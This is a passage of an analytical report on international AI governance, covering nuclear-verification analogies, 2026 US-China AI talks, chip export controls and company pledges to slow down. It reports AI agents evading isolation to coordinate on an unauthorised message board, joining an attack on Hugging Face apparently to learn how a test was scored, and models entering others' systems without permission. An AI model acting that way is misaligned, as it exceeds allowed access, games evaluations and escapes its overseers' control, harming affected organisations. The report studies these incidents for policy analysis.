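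Baker, who did the research mainly as a contractor for OpenAI, is cautiously hopeful about rules for AI that needs thousands of specialised chips. With enough preparation, Baker concludes, checking compliance would raise problems no worse than those nuclear inspectors have already handled. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missiles were, so countries should be able to tolerate disclosing where their data centres are. Baker roughly estimates that inspections would cost about as much as the IAEA's or less. The IAEA spent around $150 million on verification in 2022.

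This depends on engineers developing affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and on governments setting up a limited inspection system that they can expand quickly. The strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA began with research reactors, then covered all declared sites, and only in the 1990s began to look seriously for secret ones. That expansion took three decades, and there may be less time to build a system for AI.

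The table combines Baker's comparison with points from the other cases.

| Feature | Earlier technologies | Frontier AI | Effect on an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | Many sources of uranium | Very few makers of advanced chips | Easier |
| Size of sites | Battleships in open shipyards, but also missiles on trucks | Huge data centres, but also clusters that fit in a container | Easier for a high cap, harder for a low one |
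| Civilian value | Nuclear technology has a few uses | Nearly every industry can use AI | Harder |
| Copying | Each bomb needs its own material | Anyone with the weights can copy a model | Harder |
| Speed of change | Bomb programmes take years | Better algorithms weaken a compute cap every year | Harder |
| Developers | Mostly governments, with some private power companies | Mostly private companies | Harder, though the IAEA inspects private plants |
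| Physical traces | Uranium dust, shock waves from tests, chemicals in the air | Heat and electricity use, which other industries share | Harder |
| Shared fear | Hiroshima and the Cuban Missile Crisis | Experts and governments disagree about the danger | Harder |

Vaynman and Volpe are much more pessimistic. They compared 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use and how widely armies and industries use them. When the two uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is widespread, inspectors need a great deal of access, and every visit exposes other secrets. They call this the "dead zone" and expect military AI to fall into it. They suggest limiting what states do with AI instead of what AI they possess, although the damage may already be done by the time anyone sees a violation.

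Coe and Vaynman's argument is strongest against a ban on military AI alone. A cap on all large training runs would not require inspectors to separate military models from civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the years between the world wars, when governments could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, to prevent anyone from building tanks in secret. That would have been easier to check but might have cost the economy too much. A halt on frontier AI would also make checking easier at the expense of economic benefits, and the economic cost would be lowest before businesses come to depend on the next generation of models. Inspectors would still have to distinguish training from the ordinary use of existing models.

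### What so few cases can prove

Baker and Finke study agreements that governments signed, which makes success look more common than it is. Governments tend to sign when compliance demands little of them or is easy to check. In 2002 the United States and Russia agreed to cut their deployed warheads in a treaty with no inspections of its own. American intelligence agencies could not be confident of verifying compliance once START's inspections ended, but they expected Russia to comply because a large arsenal was expensive. Compliance with such agreements is weak evidence that a country would obey a limit it badly wanted to break.

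Coe and Vaynman reduce this bias by including failed talks, and so do Vaynman and Volpe. But judgement still plays a large part. Vaynman and Volpe place five technologies in the dead zone, and one of them, biotechnology, did produce a treaty. They count this case as support for their theory because nobody could verify compliance with the treaty. That is reasonable but makes the theory harder to refute.

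All these studies miss cheating that was never discovered. Baker thinks there was little of it in the nuclear case, since a country usually wants others to know that it has the bomb. But a country ahead in AI might prefer to hide its lead until others could no longer stop it.

It is also hard to say why governments signed these agreements. *Why Arms Control?* (Wolfsthal, 2020) credits verified agreements with keeping the nuclear arms race from getting worse. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) argues that the superpowers also used them to protect their joint dominance over other countries. The United States and China could share that motive, which might lead them to an agreement even if they disagreed about the danger of AI. Other countries would have less reason to join such an agreement.

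Fear also pushed governments toward agreement. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 gave the first push to serious nuclear arms control, according to AFSA's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations*, and Iraq's near success in building a nuclear weapon led to stronger inspections. Critics cited in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) point out that AI has had no disaster like Hiroshima to unite opinion. The Montreal Protocol is a partial exception, because governments acted on measurements and forecasts before most of the harm had occurred. But substitutes for the ozone-depleting chemicals were within reach, and governments did not fear that a rival could gain a permanent advantage by cheating for a few months.

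## What have governments agreed so far, and what divides the United States and China?

Governments have so far agreed mostly to continue discussions. Since 2023 they have signed declarations, appointed a scientific panel and promised to warn one another about accidents, but none of these steps limits how capable companies may make their AI systems. The first binding treaty on AI, a Council of Europe convention that opened for signature in September 2024, requires its members to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. It exempts national security, sets no limit on capability and does not include China.

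In 2026, the United States and China took the steps that bear most directly on the AI race. Both governments published some of these steps in writing, but others rest on television interviews with the American president or treasury secretary. China can dispute those accounts more easily than a published text, which either government can quote to the other.

### Four summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

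In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm but imposed no obligations.

The Seoul summit of May 2024 came closest to setting rules. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu, promised to define what level of risk they would find intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU said they would work on shared thresholds for severe risk before the next summit. China took part in the summit but did not sign the ministers' statement.

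The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced no thresholds. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill a promising industry. In New Delhi in February 2026, more than 80 countries, including both the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration that dealt mainly with access to AI and its economic benefits. It had roughly three times as many signatories as the Bletchley declaration, but catastrophic risk, which had been central to the Bletchley text, was now a marginal topic.

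### The United Nations panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies. One is a panel of 40 scientists who assess the evidence on AI each year. They do not cover military AI or tell governments what to do. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting where governments, companies and researchers compare experience. The Dialogue began in Geneva in July 2026 and cannot make binding rules.

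The United States opposes the UN's scientific panel on AI. The General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with China in favour and the United States and Paraguay against. An American diplomat told the assembly that the UN was overreaching. A scientific panel could in principle give rivals a common account of the danger, as measurements of the atmosphere did for ozone, but this will be hard if one of them rejects its authority.

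### The Washington summit

American and Chinese officials held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. No second round followed before President Biden left office. But in Lima in November 2024, Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

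President Trump met Xi three times in 2026. The Beijing summit in May set up new channels for talks, mostly on trade and investment. In DigiChina's forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists called the promise of these channels uncertain.

Trump lowered expectations for AI before the next summit, in Washington in September. On September 24, Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quoted him as saying that super intelligence would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is". Trump added that China took the same position, but Xi seemed to disagree. According to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026), Xi urged safeguards at the White House that same day.

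The visit did produce short written commitments. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, and to set up a channel for telling each other about incidents. The White House published its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own text the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages of both. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, gives the same two points.

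The American and Chinese texts are nearly identical except in what they call the technology. The White House wrote that the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese text still called it artificial intelligence. This disagreement is minor, but it is a reason for caution whenever only one government describes what both agreed to.

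ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported the Associated Press's judgement that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, and said the two sides would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw an effort to make the calmer relationship depend less on the two leaders getting along.

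That may take some time, because the AI talks grew out of the trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's Commerce Ministry as saying that the first exchange took place during the eighth round of trade consultations, just before the summit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side. This arrangement puts AI regularly on the agenda of officials who meet often, but a quarrel over tariffs could also interrupt the AI talks. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

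### What would set off the alarm?

Neither government has explained publicly when it would use the incident channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that neither the incidents that would count nor the information each side would share was clear. Almost two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public documents still did not specify who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

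In the power-station example, Washington could therefore keep quiet without breaking its word, because neither text defines a dangerous ability as an incident.

A real incident in 2026 showed another problem with the channel, which connects only Washington and Beijing. OpenAI disclosed that during an internal exercise in June, one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. The company found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. An American system had crossed a border without permission, which is close to what the channel is for, but the country affected was Australia.

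In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent set out more ambitious plans for the dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in charge. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) summarised the speech, and a fuller version of the same story on ChinaTechNews.com quotes his hope to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". EconoTimes pointed out that China's published summary of the September agreement contains none of these items.

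### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, for about an hour, during a summit of Pacific economies. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) is an English republication of Xinhua's readout, the official Chinese account. According to the readout, Xi said that the two countries should coordinate more closely to guard against the security risks of AI and ensure that it always stays under human control. The readout presents this as Xi's proposal, but it records the two sides as having agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

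American accounts go further. Trump told NBC that the two leaders favoured at least minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a secondary report of the interview. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the same day he told the Pacific summit that the United States opposed global rules that could control or hold back the technology. Both remarks could be sincere, since two countries might accept a few guardrails of their own while rejecting a worldwide regime. But the guardrails don't yet require anything, because nobody has defined them.

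The most specific claim came from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he describes the agreement as covering "any military decisions" at one point and only a "major military operation" at another. A small drone that picked its own target would break a rule about any decision, but perhaps not a rule about major operations. "Involved" is also a weak requirement, because an officer who approves a list of 200 targets in two minutes would meet it.

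Xinhua's readout doesn't mention military AI. China may accept Bessent's description, since it fits what Xi has said about human control, but the published Chinese text doesn't oblige it to. Bessent also said that the two countries' competition for AI supremacy would not affect the understanding. Even if he is right, a rule about military decisions could make an accidental war less likely, but companies would be in just as much of a hurry.

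| Subject | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Warning channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| Testing before release | Bessent expects an exchange of methods | Absent from the published summary |
| Guardrails | Trump told NBC that both leaders want minimum ones | Absent from Xinhua's readout |
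| Military AI | Bessent told CNBC that humans must be involved | Absent from Xinhua's readout, apart from Xi's general call for human control |

It is unclear whether the dialogue promised for November took place as a separate meeting. As of 17 November, the governments had announced no date for it. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so the leaders' conversation may have been meant as the next exchange. Neither Xinhua's readout nor Reuters' account of Bessent's interview mentions a meeting between officials or a document from one. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

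### The American case for staying ahead

In July 2025 the White House published a plan, subtitled *Winning the Race*, that calls for unchallenged American dominance in technology. In June 2026 Bessent called Chinese leadership the greatest AI risk the United States faced (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). After Shenzhen he argued that American companies needed their technological lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using to break into computers.

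When Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

The defensive argument has some merit, because a country with stronger AI can find and repair weaknesses in its own software before attackers with weaker AI discover them. But attackers would still have the weaker models, and open-weight models already match the closed frontier of about six months earlier. Also, if the danger is China getting ahead, no level of American capability is ever enough, and an agreement is acceptable only if it preserves the current gap.

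### The Chinese case for catching up safely

Chinese official sources discuss the dangers of AI more readily. On 3 November 2026 the state planning agency announced that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering an AI system's whole life, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. That month Qiushi, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). It warned that frontier models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. The LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who considers this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

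Beijing also complains about barriers to technology and trade. *Jointly promoting the healthy and orderly development of global AI* (China Economic Net, 2026), a state-media commentary written after the Washington summit, welcomed the new dialogue and suggested that the two countries work together on risk assessments, the handling of sudden incidents and global rules. It also argued that countries that put up such barriers raise the cost of innovation for everyone and leave less room for cooperation. The commentary does not name the American chip controls, but the reference would have been clear to most readers.

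None of these sources proposes a halt. China might refuse one because freezing both countries at their current levels would preserve the large American advantage in computing power. The United States also hasn't offered China the generous share of the benefits that makes a pause last longer in Gan's model.

The Qiushi essay is better evidence of what concerns Chinese officials are allowed to express than of what agreements they would sign. A party journal can publish an idea without committing the government to it. Beijing could also use domestic safety standards to control its own companies while they continue to catch up.

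### Chips

American export controls are the most concrete dispute between the two governments. Washington announced the latest rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November, the day the leaders met in Shenzhen. Until then, Chinese companies that could not import Nvidia's best chips could rent them in data centres abroad. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) reports in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* that the new rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

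The effect could be large. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (Business Times, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot AI expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best public closed models when it came out. If the best closed models kept improving, Kimi would be about eight months behind just before its next release if that came after six months, and about 14 months behind if it came after a year. Other Chinese companies might do better, and Moonshot has an interest in making the controls look harmful.

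The controls lengthen the response window, which makes a pause less risky for the United States, though the gain was small in Gan's simulation. They also give the United States something to trade in an agreement. It could offer China more chips in return for inspections of where the chips go and what they compute, though neither government has publicly proposed this.

But each new restriction gives China another reason to build its own chips. Bessent said that China is allowed to buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, under licence, but that Chinese companies have ordered few because they are trying to develop a domestic supply. He thought they were probably many years behind. If they succeed, there would be two supply chains instead of the single one that most verification plans rely on, and inspectors could no longer start from the records of a handful of factories outside China.

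China has leverage of its own in rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. It restricted exports of them in 2025 in response to American tariffs, and Washington was still trying to restore normal shipments in September 2026. George Chen, a consultant quoted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), thinks the leaders may prefer to start with easier subjects such as farm goods and build trust from there. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new chip rule to test the truce.

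### Inspectors or spies

Any limit on training would require one country to look inside the other's data centres, and both have recently shown how they would react. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers had proposed that exported chips report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Researchers hope to use such location reports for verification, but the Chinese regulator saw them as a way for American intelligence to gain access.

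Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned shortly before the Shenzhen meeting after reports of a relationship with someone suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang disputes that the person was a Chinese agent, and Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November after its board decided that his return posed no risk to national security. A proposal to let Chinese inspectors into American data centres would cause much more alarm than this private relationship did.

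Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggests a more gradual approach, according to EconoTimes. He would start with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive, though he expects distrust to make even that difficult. Testing methods might qualify, because a government can explain how it tests a model without handing over the model. Tests of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon would be a poor place to start, because someone could learn from the questions how to make one.

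### Do they mean the same thing by superintelligence?

Trump's position is hard to read because he calls all AI "super intelligence". When he opposes rules that would control it, he is rejecting tight regulation of AI in general. His remark is little evidence of whether he would accept a ban on systems that far surpass humans, and he may never have considered such a ban separately. Xinhua's readout from Shenzhen uses the phrase only for Trump's side of the conversation, in a list of areas for cooperation that also includes farm products and energy. The readout uses "AI" in Xi's passage about human control.

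Under the American usage, a treaty clause that banned the development of superintelligence would ban chatbots, so negotiators would have to specify abilities or amounts of compute instead of relying on either term.

American and Chinese statements also differ in emphasis. American officials mainly warn that the wrong country might win the race to powerful AI. The Qiushi essay warns, at least in part, that whoever builds it might lose control of it. The first fear makes a government want to hurry, while the second gives it a reason to hold back if others do. Both countries have people with each fear, so the contrast between official statements probably overstates how far apart the governments are.

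### Is Beijing racing at all?

Some specialists doubt that China is trying to build superintelligence first. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Paul Triolo think Americans largely invented that race. Chinese policy is some evidence for their view. In August 2025 China's cabinet published a plan called AI Plus, which aims to spread AI through industry, science and public services. Its targets are for adoption of AI devices and agents to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A government could meet those targets with models a year behind the frontier.

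China's weak demand for H200 chips also suggests that it isn't racing to superintelligence, since a government desperate to get there first would presumably buy every good chip it was allowed to have. However, Chinese companies could until recently rent better chips abroad, and officials may have accepted slower progress now to avoid depending on an American supplier later. That choice would make sense whether China expects a long race or isn't racing.

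The Qiushi essay complicates the doubters' case because it discusses an intelligence explosion in an official journal, evidently as something that could happen. Leaders who believe it could happen might seek an agreement, or they might decide that China has to get there first. Alibaba's plan for superintelligence shows that at least one large company is already trying to build it.

If the doubters are right, the United States could slow down at less risk than its officials claim, and Beijing might sign limits that would barely affect its plans. But if the United States slowed down on that assumption and the doubters were wrong, China would have time to catch up. A cautious government would therefore want verification either way, and doubt about China's intentions is a better argument for opening talks than for acting alone.

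### Who should write the rules, and what about everyone else?

China wants the United Nations at the centre of global AI rules. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. The United States rejects central control of AI by international bodies, as Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council in September 2025. The White House's AI plan from that summer recommends countering Chinese influence in such bodies and exporting complete American AI systems, from chips to software, to friendly countries.

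Each position suits the country that holds it. China can expect many votes in the General Assembly, where developing countries are a majority. The United States has most of the leading companies, so it does better in the market than in votes on international rules. The two countries can still agree on mild measures. In 2024, the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries develop AI skills, and each country co-sponsored the other's.

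A direct deal between the United States and China would avoid the disagreement over institutions and cover most of the world's AI hardware. But other countries could undo it, because the chip supply depends on Taiwan and the Netherlands, and data centres in many countries rent out computing power. Taiwan is also the most dangerous dispute between the two leaders, and Xi warned Trump about it at the same meeting where he called for cooperation on AI.

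Other governments may not see why they should obey a cap written by the United States and China. Countries with no frontier company often have a more immediate worry, which is having too little AI. China's 2024 resolution had more than 140 co-sponsors, which suggests that many countries share this worry. In return for compliance, the United States and China would probably have to offer access to existing models, much as richer countries paid poorer ones under the Montreal Protocol to give up harmful chemicals.

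### Would the other side keep its word?

*A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (PBS News, 2026) says in its headline that each country sees the other as the problem. Each can point to a broken promise. In 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial gain. American researchers saw fewer such attacks for a while, but by late 2018 a senior American official was accusing China of going well beyond what the agreement allowed, which China denied. This is a worrying precedent for an AI agreement, because there too the forbidden work would happen on computers and the evidence would be mostly secret.

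Chinese officials can cite the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which China and the United States both helped negotiate, as a reason to doubt American commitments. The United States left the deal in 2018 under Trump, although international inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. A new American president can usually abandon an arrangement that a predecessor made without the Senate. A formal treaty is harder to make because it needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, but American presidents have withdrawn from treaties too.

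The political systems also differ in how much outsiders can see. An engineer who discovered a secret American project could go to a journalist, a court or a member of Congress. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret project at home would take a much greater risk. Washington would therefore want more intrusive checks in China than Beijing might think fair. Beijing would want some assurance that an agreement would outlast the next American election, and inspectors can't provide that.

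### What Americans think about the speed of AI

American voters are more willing to slow down than their president. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64% of adults said development was too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% said it was too slow. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026) compares five surveys, including a September Quinnipiac University poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

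These answers don't amount to support for a treaty. Someone may think AI is moving too fast because they worry about jobs, schools or electricity bills, and still want the United States to beat China. People can also express concern in a survey without giving anything up. A fairer test would be to ask them whether they would accept a slower American programme under an agreement that inspectors could check only imperfectly.

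Public opinion varies more abroad. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. An American government that wanted to slow AI development might find it easier to persuade its own voters than the public in other countries whose participation it needed.

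So far the unease has not changed American policy toward China. Trump's party lost seats in the November 2026 midterm elections, and as of 3 December Congress was considering stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill, as The Washington Sun reported. Lawmakers who want to look tough on AI can regulate companies at home or deny chips to China, and many could vote for both. Domestic rules would give American negotiators something to ask China to match, while tighter chip controls would add to what China wants removed first.

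## What keeps AI companies from slowing down together?

Any new American law would apply to companies whose leaders have partly asked for one. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all spoke in favour of a slower pace, but their companies kept building stronger models. Some of these leaders may not have meant it, but even a company whose leader did would have found it hard to slow down alone.

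### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, named five conditions that make it easier for AI companies to hold back together: high trust, shared gains, low exposure, low advantage and shared losses. A simple calculation shows what each one does. Let *p* be the chance that a company's rival slows down. The company's payoff is *a* if both slow down, *b* if it slows down alone, *c* if only the rival does, and *d* if neither does. Slowing down is the better choice when

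*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Trust is the company's estimate of *p*, and each of the other conditions changes one payoff. For illustration, suppose *a* is 10, *b* is 2, *c* is 8 and *d* is 4. The company should slow down if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. Any one of the changes below lowers that threshold to 33%.

| Condition | What it means | Change in payoff |
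|---|---|---|
| Shared gains | Slowing down together is worth more | *a* rises from 10 to 12 |
| Low exposure | Slowing down alone costs less | *b* rises from 2 to 3 |
| Low advantage | Racing past a cautious rival is worth less | *c* falls from 8 to 6 |
| Shared losses | An all-out race is worse for everyone | *d* falls from 4 to 3 |

If *c* rises to 10 or more, no amount of trust is enough, and the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma.

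### The break-in at Hugging Face

The events of 2026 strengthened the last condition, shared losses, the most. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how OpenAI would score the test.

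The attack did little economic damage and hurt nobody. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued that a more capable swarm with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gives no calculation to support this forecast. He also urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it.

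OpenAI's rivals had reason to listen. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta has disclosed an incident of its own. But so far the consequences have been uneven. When California sued over the Hugging Face attack in November, it named only OpenAI (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026). A competitor could see that lawsuit as a chance to get ahead.

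### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's September essay gives two reasons to slow down: the Hugging Face attack, and a drastic acceleration in AI progress since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He thinks the 2023 proposals for a pause made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Today's models are different, he argues, and an extra year or two of safety research before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

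He proposes three steps, which need not happen in strict order:

1. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators, independent assessors with ongoing, employee-like access. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
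3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. This step matters most for trust because, without it, a company that promises to slow down can keep using its newest model in-house without rivals noticing. But an evaluator at one company doesn't tell that company anything about its competitors. Each company would need its own evaluators and some way to learn what the others' evaluators had found.

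### What the companies did next

Trent (2026) notes in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all gave their support within hours.

Some of OpenAI's actions afterwards favoured caution, while others favoured speed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that on 29 September OpenAI launched products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, including a personal assistant. Altman also said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Yet it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, and The New York Times reported the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. In November OpenAI's chief scientist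 proposed the common limit on pretraining loss, which depends on other developers joining.

Musk and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, signed a White House accord that day. It commits xAI and Google to audits but not to slowing AI development.

Anthropic did more on its own. In October it agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices. On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) summarised the measures it announced. The company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if its safety work wasn't ready. It moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It had also held one frontier model back from full in-house use and paused the general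 release of new ones.

Anthropic's six-week training delay shows how a company that slows down alone can lose ground to competitors. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports Amodei's view that six weeks is a lot when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would use up nearly half its lead. The actual loss is probably smaller, because the company could keep doing research and selling its existing models while it waited.

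### A speed limit of 14 days

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long as his own company will. The Straits Times attributes the gap to pressure on AI companies from investors and competitors. Amodei said Anthropic's wait may get longer.

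At today's pace, waiting 14 days to use a new model would delay Anthropic's research very little. Suppose the new model would speed up research by 20% compared with the old one. Researchers would keep working with the old model during the wait, so it would set them back by a little over two days. A 90-day wait would set them back by 15 days.

The rule would matter more if AI began to build its successors rapidly. A company that waited 14 days before using each generation to build the next could complete at most 26 generations a year, however fast its AI worked. With a 90-day wait, the limit would be four. A short wait does little to slow development now, but it could prevent the runaway acceleration that Amodei fears. As long as the rule is voluntary, Anthropic decides which models count as advancing the frontier, and it can drop the rule if a rival pulls ahead.

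A rival might well race past a cautious competitor, because automation raises the reward for doing so. In November METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. That is close to the doubling in Anthropic's definition of dangerous research automation. A company that stopped its research for six weeks while a rival worked at double speed would fall behind by about twelve weeks of progress at the old rate.

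### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's name for AI). Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Amazon, which makes the best American open-weight model, did not sign.

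webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes the text at length. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should set up four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and how well they are aligned, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and keep them from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
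3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord says it may make sense to turn the measures into law over time, but it contains no penalties and no limit on capability or speed. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president also prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished.

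The accord could build some trust. If all six companies hired demanding auditors and the auditors shared their findings with each other, each company would learn something about the others' precautions. But the outside layer requires less than Amodei's embedded evaluators, since an auditor who visits once a year could satisfy it. In the power-station example, the American company would have to monitor the new ability and report it to its board, but could then finish training the model.

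### Why rivals can't simply agree

Amodei's second step, coordination among companies, could violate competition law. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn a plain agreement between competitors to limit output without considering whether it had benefits. An agreement to release fewer models, or to release them later, looks very much like one. A company that violates the act can be fined $100 million or more, its managers can be imprisoned for up to ten years, and its customers can sue for three times their losses.

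Under American antitrust law, a good motive does not excuse an agreement to limit competition. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that competition on price would lead to unsafe buildings, and the court answered that only Congress could decide that competition was harmful. There is also reason to be suspicious when rivals agree to go slowly. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay devices that reduce pollution. The carmakers settled the case without admitting guilt.

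Anthropic can still delay its own model, because that involves no agreement with competitors. Companies can develop common safety tests, which courts judge by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. They can also lobby together for a law. Promising to slow down if named competitors do the same is much riskier. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination "are legally challenging" and need government support.

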